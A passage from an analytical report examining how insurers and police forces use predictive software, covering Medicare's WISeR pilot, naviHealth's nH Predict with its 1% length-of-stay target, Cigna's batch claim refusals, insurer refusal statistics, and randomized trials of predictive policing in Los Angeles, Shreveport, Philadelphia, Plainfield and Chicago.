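| Spinal steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for the pilot but never included | −2% | +5% |

The last row is a check on other explanations. If doctors in the pilot states had been cutting back on such procedures anyway, use of the services that CMS left out should also have fallen sharply. It barely changed, and the difference from other states was not statistically significant. The pilot therefore probably caused most of the fall in the services it covered, although the gap of seven percentage points in the last row means that some of the fall may have had another cause.

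The records also include patients with other kinds of insurance, to whom the pilot does not apply, so the drop among traditional Medicare patients may have been steeper than the recorded drop. Patients who crossed a state border for treatment, as Curry considered doing, would make the drop look steeper than it was by lowering the count in the pilot states and raising it elsewhere, but there were probably too few of them to matter much.

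The effect faded between the first quarter and the second. Doctors may have learned how to document their requests, or contractors may have worked through their backlogs, so that patients got their injections late instead of not at all. If Medicare only postponed a treatment, the savings disappear once the patient gets it.

Neprash and Barnett could not determine whether the avoided procedures would have been wasteful. Levin-Scherz calls the services low-value but accepts that some patients might benefit from them. A fall in use combines correct refusals, wrong refusals and requests that doctors never made because of the trouble. The study is good evidence that the pilot reduces treatment. Finding out whether it reduces waste would require examining the records of the patients who went without treatment and following their health.

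### Earlier auditors who worked for a share

Medicare has paid private reviewers a share before. Its recovery auditors look for overpayments in claims Medicare has already paid, and GAO notes that they earn a contingency fee, which is a share of the money they recover. In the early years of the national programme, the share was between 9% and 12.5%. An auditor had to return its fee if the hospital or doctor won an appeal, much as WISeR contractors must.

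Despite that rule, hospitals and doctors disputed many findings. In 2013, the health department's inspector general reported that they had appealed about 6% of the overpayments the auditors identified in 2010 and 2011, and won 44% of those appeals. The backlog of appeals then grew so large that in 2014 CMS offered to pay hospitals 68% of the disputed amounts if they dropped their appeals over short inpatient stays.

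Hospitals presumably appealed the cases they thought they could win, so the 44% is not an error rate for all the auditors' findings. But the appeals reversed fewer than 3% of all the findings (44% of 6%). If WISeR refusals were reversed at the same rate, a contractor with a $500 fee would keep about $485 of it on average, and the threat of losing the fee would hardly influence its decisions.

The two arrangements differ mainly in who is harmed by a wrong refusal. Recovery auditors reviewed claims after the patient had been treated, so the dispute was over money, and the hospital had a large sum at stake and staff who knew how to appeal. WISeR contractors mostly decide before treatment, so a wrong refusal harms the patient, who may not know it was wrong. Appeals could therefore correct fewer errors in WISeR than they did under the recovery auditors, although the pilot also allows resubmissions,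 which are quicker and cheaper than appeals.

### The pilot in Congress

Four Democratic senators asked GAO whether CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it, and on 12 May 2026 GAO concluded that it should have. The health department had argued that the notice launching the pilot was only guidance and left Medicare's coverage rules unchanged. GAO answered that the notice moved decisions to companies that use new technology and are paid differently, and that both the technology and the form of payment could affect which claims Medicare pays. It said the actual effects were unclear. GAO made a legal finding about what the payment could do and did not examine any refusals.

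The ruling let Democrats try to repeal the pilot under a law that gives Congress a fast way to overturn new rules. The Senate defeated the attempt 46 to 50 in a party-line vote in July (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Opposition extended beyond Democrats, however. A month earlier, the Republican-led House appropriations committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred any federal money for WISeR or similar programmes in traditional Medicare.

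That bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap that left the pilot running until at least 11 December 2026, when the funding expires. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and a task force of House Democrats has recommended ending the pilot. CMS postponed two planned services in April, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, but it has also considered expanding the pilot. A planning document from June 2025, among the records that EFF obtained, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Wrongly refusing one of these services, or delaying it by several weeks, could do far more harm than refusing or delaying a steroid injection.

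## Targets that tie human reviewers to the prediction

In WISeR, a clinician must review a request before the contractor can refuse it. A rule like this protects patients only if reviewers can disagree with the software without being penalized. A deployer can keep its reviewers but take away that freedom by setting a target for how often they agree with the system, or by assigning so many cases an hour that they can only finish by accepting its outputs. It can also require written reasons only when reviewers disagree with an output, or discipline those who disagree too often.

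A quota, combined with extra paperwork for rejections, can force even a careful reviewer to accept flags they know are wrong. Suppose an official at the invented benefits agency must close 40 flagged claims in an eight-hour day. Accepting a flag takes 5 minutes, and rejecting one takes 25 because it requires written reasons. Accepting all 40 would take 200 minutes, and each rejection adds 20, so the official can reject at most 14 in the 480 minutes available. At the detector's precision of 29%, about 28 of the 40 flags are wrong. The official would have to accept about half of the wrong flags, even after identifying all of them.

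### How nH Predict estimates a stay

The best-documented target of this kind involved nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, manages this care for private Medicare Advantage insurers, mostly in nursing homes that provide skilled nursing and therapy. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the program in 2023, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints their articles.

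A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation. They also answer questions about daily tasks, such as how much help the patient needs to eat with a spoon or get to the toilet. The program looks for similar people in a database of 6 million earlier patients. It then produces a report on the patient's mobility and mental capacity, with estimated therapy hours, a length of stay and a target discharge date.

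The estimate for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her thousands of dollars.

Past stays are an imperfect guide to what a patient needs. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that people also leave nursing homes because they cannot pay or have poor insurance. The program would learn from those early departures as if the patients had recovered. naviHealth could not point to any peer-reviewed study of the program's accuracy. Several former employees still found the program useful for understanding a patient's condition and objected only to how managers used it.

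### From 3% to 1%

According to internal documents obtained by STAT, naviHealth set case managers a target in 2022 of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023 it narrowed this to less than 1%. The target applied to the combined stays of a case manager's patients. If the program predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, the 2023 target allowed them just under 101.

An average lets one patient stay longer if others leave early, but the margin was small. One case manager had 27 patients at a time, and 40 in a busy week. If the program allotted each of the 27 patients 17 days, as it did for one of them, the 1% allowance would be less than five days in total. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other care providers, described a patient whom the program expected to leave after 13.2 days. Doctors had prescribed that patient intravenous medicine for another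 16 days, which is more than three times the case manager's allowance.

Chance alone would make many case managers miss the target. Suppose the program is right on average, but patients' real needs differ from its estimates with a standard deviation of 10 days. Someone with 27 patients at a time and 17-day stays sees about 580 patients a year, to whom the program allots 9,860 days. The standard deviation of the yearly total is then

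10 × √580 ≈ 241 days

while the 1% allowance is only 99 days. About 34% of case managers would exceed it in a given year through bad luck with their patients, compared with 11% under the 3% target. To be safe, a case manager would have to send some patients home sooner than the program predicted.

The two targets may not be strictly comparable. The 2023 document counted "short stays", in which a patient chooses to go home early or soon returns to hospital, while the 2022 document did not mention them. Counting short stays makes a target easier to meet, but it also means that a patient who deteriorates and goes back to hospital improves the case manager's figures.

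Former case managers said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. In spring 2023, naviHealth fired one of them, an occupational therapist named Amber Lynch. She had missed several performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Her dismissal therefore doesn't show whether she would have been fired for missing the length-of-stay target alone. As early as 2021, however, managers had questioned whether employees who repeatedly asked for longer stays needed retraining.

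Case managers assembled the records and recommended either more care or a refusal, and one of naviHealth's doctors made the final decision. Nothing in STAT's account indicates that the doctors also had the 1% target. But when staff complained that one doctor kept overruling their recommendations for more care, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The target gave the case manager, who knew the patient, a reason not to ask for more days, and if the supervisor was right, the doctor who could grant them might not have read the file. naviHealth said it was unaware of the complaint and that it trained doctors to read all the documents.

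Managers also tracked how many patients appealed under each case manager. One former employee said a supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that naviHealth could start another review. Gloria Bent won two appeals over her husband's care after brain surgery and lost a third within days. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with what proved to be bacterial meningitis. naviHealth said repeated refusals could happen because an obstacle to discharge, such as a missing wheelchair ramp, had gone away, or because it disagreed with the appeal decision.

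### UnitedHealth's defence and the lawsuits

UnitedHealth rejects the claim that naviHealth used the program to deny care or gave staff incentives to do so. It says that medical directors decide every refusal under Medicare's coverage rules, and that the prediction is a guide for families and nursing homes. According to naviHealth, the 1% target was one of several measures, used company-wide data and did not apply to individual patients. If a case manager missed it, supervisors would look into the reasons.

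There are good reasons to monitor how long patients stay: nursing homes have long profited from keeping them longer than necessary, and most people would rather recover at home, where they are also less likely to catch an infection. If one case manager's patients stay far longer than another's, a supervisor should ask why. But a supervisor who wanted accurate decisions would worry just as much about patients who left too early, and the target STAT describes penalised only extra days. Even if doctors make the refusals, as UnitedHealth states, the complaint could still hold, because the prediction could determine when a case reached a doctor and what the case manager recommended.

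The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth then tried to limit the first stage of evidence gathering to the named patients, and the court refused (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

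That March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over its projected savings on post-hospital care and records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended coverage. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the program's source code. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class-action status and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. Those dates may slip, because in September the court gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose new deadlines (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

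The court also allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The defence matters because the plaintiffs want compensation for overpriced insurance as well as unpaid nursing home bills. In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they argue that members overpaid because they did not get the promised reviews.

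Humana, another naviHealth client, faces a similar suit in Kentucky. In a *Rule 26F Report* (2025), a filing on how the case should proceed, Humana denied using nH Predict to refuse coverage and said that doctors decided each case individually. The *Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to request class status and Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond. Neither suit has reached trial, so neither court has decided whether the program replaced a doctor's judgement.

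### The 90% error rate

Many accounts of these lawsuits, including Ars Technica's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care* (2023), put nH Predict's error rate at 90%. The number comes from the plaintiffs, who allege that more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against Humana makes this allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove. It also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a KFF study of a different kind of insurance, plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

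Even if both figures were right, they would reveal very little about the other refusals. Let a be the share of refusals that patients appeal and r the share of appeals that succeed. If every appeal reaches the correct answer, the share of all refusals that were wrong lies between

ar and ar + (1 − a)

The lower limit applies if every unchallenged refusal was right, and the upper limit applies if every one was wrong. With a at 0.2% and r at 90%, the limits are 0.18% and 99.98%.

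The true share could be lower than 90% because patients and doctors tend to appeal the refusals they expect to overturn. It could be higher if the sickest patients are least able to appeal. Some reversals happen only because the doctor sends a missing document, so the first reviewer may have been right on the evidence available.

The figure also covers only refusals, while nH Predict makes an estimate for every patient. Suppose it makes 1,000 estimates, 100 patients receive a refusal, 10 appeal and 9 win. The reversal rate is 90%, but the program could have been accurate for almost all 1,000 patients or for hardly any. To measure its error rate, researchers would have to compare the days predicted with the days needed for every patient, including those who never received a refusal.

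A very high reversal rate would still be a serious warning about the insurer's own review, because it would mean that decisions were usually overturned when someone appealed them. A company that knew this and still tightened its target would have had good reason to doubt what it was doing.

### How often patients appeal

Better figures exist for prior authorization in Medicare Advantage as a whole. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. That comes to roughly 380,000 reversals, while 3.6 million refusals were never appealed. Using these numbers in the formula, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9% to 98%.

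Refusal rates can also mislead when insurers require permission for different numbers of services. Multiplying the rate by the number of requests per member gives a different picture:

| Insurer | Requests per member | Share refused | Refusals per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

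UnitedHealth had the highest refusal rate of the large insurers and Elevance the lowest, yet their members received about the same number of refusals. Centene's members received nearly three times as many, and 95.5% of the appeals against Centene succeeded.

KFF's data do not separate nursing home care from other services or show which refusals involved software. They also leave out many disputes over ending a stay the insurer had already approved, which is where the 1% target applied. STAT found that fast-track appeals against the end of rehabilitation cover in Medicare Advantage rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022, partly because more people had joined these plans.

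### Refusals at three insurers

*Refusal of Recovery*, published in October 2024 by the Democratic majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on internal documents the subcommittee obtained from UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. UnitedHealth refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. At Humana, the refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with complex needs, rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. The rate at CVS stayed fairly stable, but the company required permission for many more of these services.

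In 2022, UnitedHealth and CVS denied requests for care after a hospital stay at about three times their overall denial rates. Humana denied them at more than 16 times its overall rate.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota cited UnitedHealth's increase when it ordered the company to produce documents from before it used nH Predict. The timing gives reason to suspect that the program contributed, but the subcommittee counted requests to enter a facility, while the 1% target concerned how long patients stayed. However, two naviHealth employees told STAT that reviewers had also used the program to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023. UnitedHealth said the Senate staff had misrepresented its practices and ignored Medicare rules that call for closer scrutiny of such care.

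The subcommittee also found forecasts of what automation would save. CVS used AI in a project to reduce its spending on nursing homes, and within months it projected savings of more than $77 million over three years, far above its first estimate. UnitedHealth tested a tool that helped staff review requests, and found that it shortened reviews and raised the refusal rate. In its minutes, the company attributed the increase to evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. That explanation may be correct, but someone would have to re-examine the additional refusals to check it.

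### Refusals in 1.2 seconds

Human review can become cursory even when reviewers have no target for agreeing with the system. The health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which compares the code for a test or treatment with the codes for the patient's diagnosis. If they do not match Cigna's list of accepted pairs, the system sends the claim to a doctor to refuse. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

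The doctors could work so fast because they signed refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that they did not open the patients' files. The average of 1.2 seconds therefore reflects how long they took to sign whole batches, without reviewing the claims in any useful sense.

Cigna answered that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, fairly cheap tests. Cigna also said the check happened after treatment and so could not deny anyone care. This is a significant difference from nH Predict, though a patient may still get the bill. According to Healthcare Dive, Cigna denied wrongdoing in lawsuits in California and Connecticut. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) listed the California case as still active in September 2026. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

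### A return on the tool or cheaper care

Most of the causal test's first three questions can be answered for nH Predict. UnitedHealth paid $2.5 billion for naviHealth, which had won clients by offering to share the savings from managing their patients' care. Patrick Conway, who ran the UnitedHealth unit responsible for naviHealth, and his colleagues reported savings of more than 20% per episode of care in a 2022 paper. STAT estimated that this was worth several hundred million dollars a year to UnitedHealth. The rule for reviewers also changed from 3% to 1%, and former staff said they had been freer to use their own judgement before the takeover.

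The fourth question, whether documents connect the target to the promised return, remains open. The 2023 goals document says the target is meant to "ensure appropriate utilization", which in insurers' language means paying for no more care than a patient needs. The published extracts do not mention the purchase price or a promised saving. In another document, supervisors counted the tens of thousands of days that appeals had added to stays, which shows that they wanted to spend less on nursing homes. But Medicare pays a private plan a fixed monthly sum for each member, so the insurer would want shorter stays even if it had never bought any software.

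The missing evidence of why the 1% target was set, if it exists, should be among the records that the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce. A memo showing that the target was set to reach the savings forecast at the takeover would confirm that it came from pressure to justify the purchase. Without such a memo, that pressure is a plausible explanation, but the ordinary wish to cut costs is at least as plausible.

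The CVS forecast is closer to a business case because it attached a sum to a particular AI project. But the subcommittee's main findings do not include a target that tied CVS's reviewers to the output. At Cigna, ProPublica found an estimate that adding one nerve test to the PxDx list would save about $2.4 million a year, so Cigna knew what it expected to gain when it chose which claims the system would refuse. But the estimate covered only payments for the test and did not address whether PxDx had earned back its cost.

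### Rules that require a clinician to decide

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical need on each patient's circumstances. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* explains that a physician or another professional with suitable expertise must also review a denial before the insurer issues it. CMS told STAT that insurers cannot end a patient's care based on a prediction alone, and that a clinician must first reassess the patient.

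CMS proposed further safeguards on AI for 2026 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025. That rule did make clear that patients can appeal decisions insurers make during treatment, as well as before or after it.

Several states have passed similar laws. Since January 2025, California has allowed only licensed clinicians to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and has required software to take account of the patient's own medical history. Maryland and Nebraska also restrict refusals by software. Texas bars companies that review treatment for insurers from using an automated system to make all or part of a decision to refuse care. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal personally and use independent judgement. Where they apply, these laws could restrict a system like PxDx, because signing a list of unread claims is hard to call independent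 judgement.

They do much less about a target like naviHealth's. UnitedHealth and Humana already say that a doctor makes every decision to deny coverage, and a UnitedHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that its practices were consistent with the 2024 rules. The target applied to case managers, who influence the decision before it reaches a doctor. Federal auditors could object if the target led doctors to ignore a patient's circumstances, but they would have to prove this from individual files. State laws offer Medicare Advantage members little help because federal law overrides most of them, as it did several claims in the Minnesota suit.

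Sending a case to a doctor does not always help the patient. Until November 2023, naviHealth's nurses and therapists could approve rehabilitation for many patients but had to pass requests from most permanent nursing home residents to its doctors. Employees told STAT that the doctors almost always refused them. naviHealth disputed this and said the cases needed a doctor because they were complex. It later let the nurses and therapists approve more of these residents' requests themselves.

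An older section of the Texas Insurance Code is more directly relevant. It restricts review companies from basing staff performance standards on the number of refusals or on reductions in length of stay. A 1% limit on days beyond the prediction looks much like such a standard, but a Medicare Advantage plan could argue that federal law overrides this section too.

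## What police forces and their suppliers count as success

Days in a nursing home are easy to count, so naviHealth could tell exactly who had missed its 1% target. Police forces often buy software to prevent crime, but nobody can count crimes that didn't happen, so forces and their suppliers tend to report what they can count, such as alerts, arrests and hours of patrol. These outputs don't measure a system's effect, which is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it.

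### Outputs and effects

Suppose a force pays $500,000 a year for a system and credits it with 100 arrests, which comes to $5,000 each. If officers would have made 90 of those arrests anyway, because a witness had already called, the system added only ten, at $50,000 each. With C for the cost, y₁ for arrests with the system and y₀ for arrests without it,

cost per extra arrest = C / (y₁ − y₀)

The force can get C and y₁ from its own records, but it has to estimate y₀ from similar places or days without the system. A force that divides the cost by the number of arrests is assuming that y₀ is zero, the value that makes the system look best.

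Comparing crime before and after can mislead too. Imagine 50 streets that each average ten burglaries a month, with some variation by chance. If the force sends patrols to the streets that had 15 last month, burglaries there will probably fall by about a third even if the patrols have no effect. Choosing the streets at random from a list of candidates avoids this problem.

Percentages can also make a tiny gain look large. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a method that finds six future killers in a group of 100,000 people, where the old method found one. That is a 500% improvement, but police would still have to intervene with all 100,000 people to reach the six.

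### The founders' trial in Los Angeles

PredPol, a company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold software that predicted where crimes would happen. It adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. The software divided a city into boxes 150 metres wide and estimated the rate of crime in each one:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's usual rate, estimated from a year of reports. Each earlier crime, at time tᵢ, adds a risk that fades at a speed set by ω. The average number of further crimes that one crime sets off is θ. Every day the software ranked the boxes and put the top 20 on a map for each shift.

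Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested predictive policing software in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) over 510 division-days between 2011 and 2013. Each day the software and a crime analyst separately chose boxes on a map, and officers were randomly assigned one of the two maps. The maps looked the same, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. They spent whatever time they could spare in the boxes.

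The software predicted better than the analysts did. In one division, on days when officers were not using the predictions being scored, its boxes contained 4.7% of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, compared with 2.1% for the analyst's. The software also did better in two districts in Kent, England, but by a smaller margin. However, the analysts in Los Angeles mostly relied on the past week's crimes, whereas the software had a year of data and kept 97% of its boxes from one day to the next. Some of its advantage may have come from staying with places that had a long record of crime, and a much cheaper map could also show those places.

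Mohler and colleagues estimated the effect on crime by comparing each day's crimes with the minutes officers had spent in the boxes. When officers used the software's maps, an average amount of patrol was associated with 7.4% less crime than would have been expected with no patrol in the boxes. The 95% interval, calculated from their standard errors, runs from about 1% to 14%. For patrols guided by analysts, the estimate was 3.5% less crime, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 4% rise.

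Mohler and colleagues reported a significant effect for the software and no significant effect for the analysts. This does not establish that the software did better, because the difference between the two estimates is only about 0.8 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of evaluations, nevertheless describes the 7.4% as a reduction compared with the analysts' patrols.

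The 7.4% figure has a further problem, because the random draw determined which map officers carried but not how long they spent in the boxes. On a day with many crimes, officers have more calls to answer and less time to patrol the boxes, so high crime and low patrol time will tend to occur together even if patrols deter nobody.

Counting crimes under each map avoids this, because a random draw decided which map was used each day. Mohler and colleagues' published counts work out to 5.6 crimes a day in Foothill and 8.4 in Southwest under both maps. In North Hollywood, there were 8.7 a day with the software's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. Overall, crime was about 1% lower on days with the software's map. The trial recorded too few crimes to distinguish a 1% difference from zero, or from the roughly 4% that the two patrol estimates would imply.

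Mohler and colleagues also projected savings of $17.3 million a year if the whole LAPD used the software. They calculated this against a baseline of no patrol. They estimated that patrols guided by analysts would save $8.2 million, so the software would add at most about $9 million. These sums include losses to victims and offenders, which are not part of a police budget.

Two of the seven researchers had founded PredPol, three sat on its board of advisers, and the other two worked for the police forces in the trial. They declared the company ties in the paper. A supplier has an obvious reason to publish a savings figure, but nothing in the paper indicates that the LAPD needed one to defend a purchase.

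### Shreveport and Philadelphia

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own model with a federal grant, and the research institute RAND evaluated it in 2012. Three districts, chosen at random from matched pairs, received maps of the blocks where the model predicted property crime in the coming month. The other three sent officers to places with recent crimes. Both groups had money for overtime, so the trial came close to isolating what the predictions added.

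RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictions, but with only six districts, the trial was probably too small to detect a modest effect. The districts also used the maps differently, and the hours they put in fell by more than 60% between the first month and the last. In the first four months, property crime in two of the three districts with predictions fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts, a statistically significant drop. In the last three months it rose, but not significantly.

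The Shreveport police let outsiders report everything. A department that wanted to promote the programme could have published only the 35%. It could also have quoted RAND's estimate that the districts with predictions spent 6% to 10% less than the others, which might only mean that they did less work. The nearest thing to financial pressure in Shreveport was some leftover grant money, which the department used to extend the trial when it no longer had enough staff to run it properly.

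In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested a rival product called HunchLab. They had no financial ties to its maker, though several worked for the police department. They randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In one group, officers heard at roll call which three small areas the software had picked. The second group also had a marked car that patrolled only those areas for eight hours a day, and the third had an unmarked car. The fourth group worked as usual, without the software.

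Over three months in the summer of 2015, the districts with marked cars had 31% fewer property crimes in and around the predicted areas than the control districts. The 95% interval runs from 73% fewer to 78% more. Property crime was slightly higher in the other two groups than in the control districts. In a second phase, on violent crime, none of the three approaches showed a benefit.

The areas were so small that there was little crime to prevent. In the five control districts, 68 property crimes took place in and around the predicted areas during patrol hours over the whole phase. If marked cars had prevented 31% of them, about 3,600 hours of patrol would have prevented 21 crimes, or one for every 170 hours.

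Even a precise estimate of 31% would not have shown that the software was worth buying, because the control districts had neither the predictions nor a dedicated car. A car sent to the previous year's worst corners might have done just as well. Ratcliffe and colleagues acknowledged this openly, since they wanted to find out what police should do in predicted areas, not how good HunchLab was. They also made the software less accurate by restricting it, for example by requiring it to select three areas in every district, even the quiet ones.

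| Trial | Compared with | Main result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2011–13 | No patrol in the boxes | 7.4% less crime | 1% to 14% less |
| Los Angeles, 2011–13 | Days with analysts' maps | About 1% less crime | Compatible with no difference |
| Shreveport, 2012 | Patrols of recent hot spots | No greater fall in crime | Only six districts |
| Philadelphia, 2015 | Usual policing, no dedicated car | 31% less property crime with a marked car | 73% less to 78% more |

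In CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia (PA) Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)*, the Justice Department's reviewers concluded that the experiment probably did not have its intended effects on crime. Together, the trials do not rule out a useful effect from visible patrols in small areas, but they give much less reason to pay for software to choose those areas.

### Fewer than 100 hits in Plainfield

In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, compared 23,631 of Geolitica's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported to the police in 2018. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime in type, place and shift, a success rate below half a per cent.

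Geolitica had long argued that officers who visit a predicted place deter the crime, which would make a correct prediction look wrong. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) therefore had to exclude every place that officers had visited. Of the 38 police departments the reporters asked, only Plainfield supplied enough patrol data to do this. Officers there had visited just 129 of the predicted places, and the police said those visits were coincidental.

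The software performed very badly in Plainfield, but it could not have scored well on this measure, because it made about 80 predictions a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes of any type in one day. Even if every crime on the worst day had happened in a different predicted place, almost three-quarters of that day's predictions would have been wrong.

The Los Angeles trial would have looked nearly as bad by this standard. In the division where the software predicted 4.7% of the crimes, it drew 4,680 boxes and 46 crimes fell inside them, so at most 1% of the boxes were right. The founders reported the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes, and The Markup reported the share of predictions that came true. Neither number measures how many crimes the software prevented.

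The software almost certainly had no successes in Plainfield, because the police barely used it. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that they got rid of it for that reason, and that they could have spent the money on a summer mentoring programme. A contract listed $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. At that price the department could drop the software without much embarrassment, and there is no sign that anyone there tried to make it look successful.

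The supplier, Geolitica, advertised a success on its website with praise from a Plainfield sergeant, since retired. He described a robbery ten feet from a predicted spot and said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted areas. Guarino did not recognise the incident. Out of thousands of predictions, a few will be close to a crime by chance, so a supplier can nearly always find such a story.

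### Patrol hours from parked cars

The LAPD kept detailed records of a different output, the hours officers spent in the places its programmes selected. It called these hours "dosage". The *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, examined them for PredPol and for Operation LASER, which directed officers to areas with gun and gang violence.

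LASER's total for 2018 was 138,498 hours. Slightly more than half came from cars that were not in service, meaning parked and empty. The department said it included them because even a parked police car can deter criminals. That is reasonable for a car left on a street corner, but three of the zones contained police buildings, and cars parked there may have contributed up to a third of the citywide total.

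The hours recorded for PredPol were no more reliable. For 2018, one of the department's systems recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area, while PredPol's own system recorded 901. In Harbor, the department's system recorded 9 hours and PredPol's recorded 373. The inspector general also found that 74% of the 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes in January 2019 lasted less than a minute. Most of these were probably officers driving past. The most visited location, with 458 visits, included a police building.

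Citywide, PredPol hours rose by 41% between 2017 and 2018 while vehicle crime fell by 3%. The inspector general declined to draw a conclusion from these figures because the hours were unreliable and many other things affect crime, but a police chief could still present them as a success. Violent crime fell by 5% inside LASER zones and by 4% outside them. In six of the 13 areas the inspector general compared, the zones did no better than their surroundings.

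PredPol was free to the LAPD by then, apart from some indirect costs, so the department had no licence fee to defend. The inspector general also described the department as open about the problems and already working on better ways to track hours. This looks like weak measurement, and there is little sign of pressure to justify a purchase. The department's leaders had some personal stake in the approach. MyNewsLA described the chief, Michel Moore, as one of the department's top experts on crime data, and he told the commission that data-driven strategies improve policing. Yet within weeks Moore and other leaders ended LASER. A spokesman called its data "inconsistent", according to a news agency story that Government Technology republished. The LAPD dropped PredPol the following year, citing its budget.

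### Chicago's list of people at risk

In March 2013, the Chicago police gave district commanders a list of 426 people whom a statistical model had helped identify as likely victims of gun violence. The model counted how often police had arrested a person together with someone who was later murdered, or with an associate of a murder victim. The department wanted to prevent shootings but let the commanders decide how.

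Most police did little with the list. Saunders and colleagues at RAND attended 48 presentations by commanders at the department's performance meetings, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of them. According to interviews, officers usually visited the people on it or looked out for them on patrol. The researchers wondered whether this counted as a prevention strategy.

The researchers could not run a randomised trial because the department was unwilling to choose people at random. But it had left some high-scoring people off the list, so the researchers weighted 17,754 other people with arrest records to resemble those on the list in age, criminal history and earlier contact with the police. Over the following year, people on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested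 for a shooting.

The department could have presented the list as a success by counting arrests. Saunders and colleagues suggested another explanation for the extra arrests: some officers had used the list to find suspects in unsolved shootings. In that case, the extra arrests partly reflect where police looked. Some may still have been correct, and solving shootings has value. But the list was intended to protect the people on it, and it had apparently made them more likely to be arrested without making them safer. The comparison was imperfect because people on the list still had higher risk scores than the comparison group after weighting, and the researchers could adjust for this only statistically.

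The citywide figures could also be mistaken for evidence of success. When the researchers tested for a change in April 2013, just after the list came out, they found about 3.9 fewer homicides a month in Chicago than the earlier pattern predicted. When they repeated the test with false starting dates, they found a similar drop before the list existed. Testing only the true date would have made the list appear to save almost 50 lives a year.

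The US Justice Department paid for the pilot, and the evaluation contains no sign that anyone in Chicago had promised a return on it. It found that the police department's leaders hardly followed up on the programme. Its findings apply to the first version of the model, which its makers had revised several times by 2016. Chicago stopped using the list in 2019.

### Gunshot alerts

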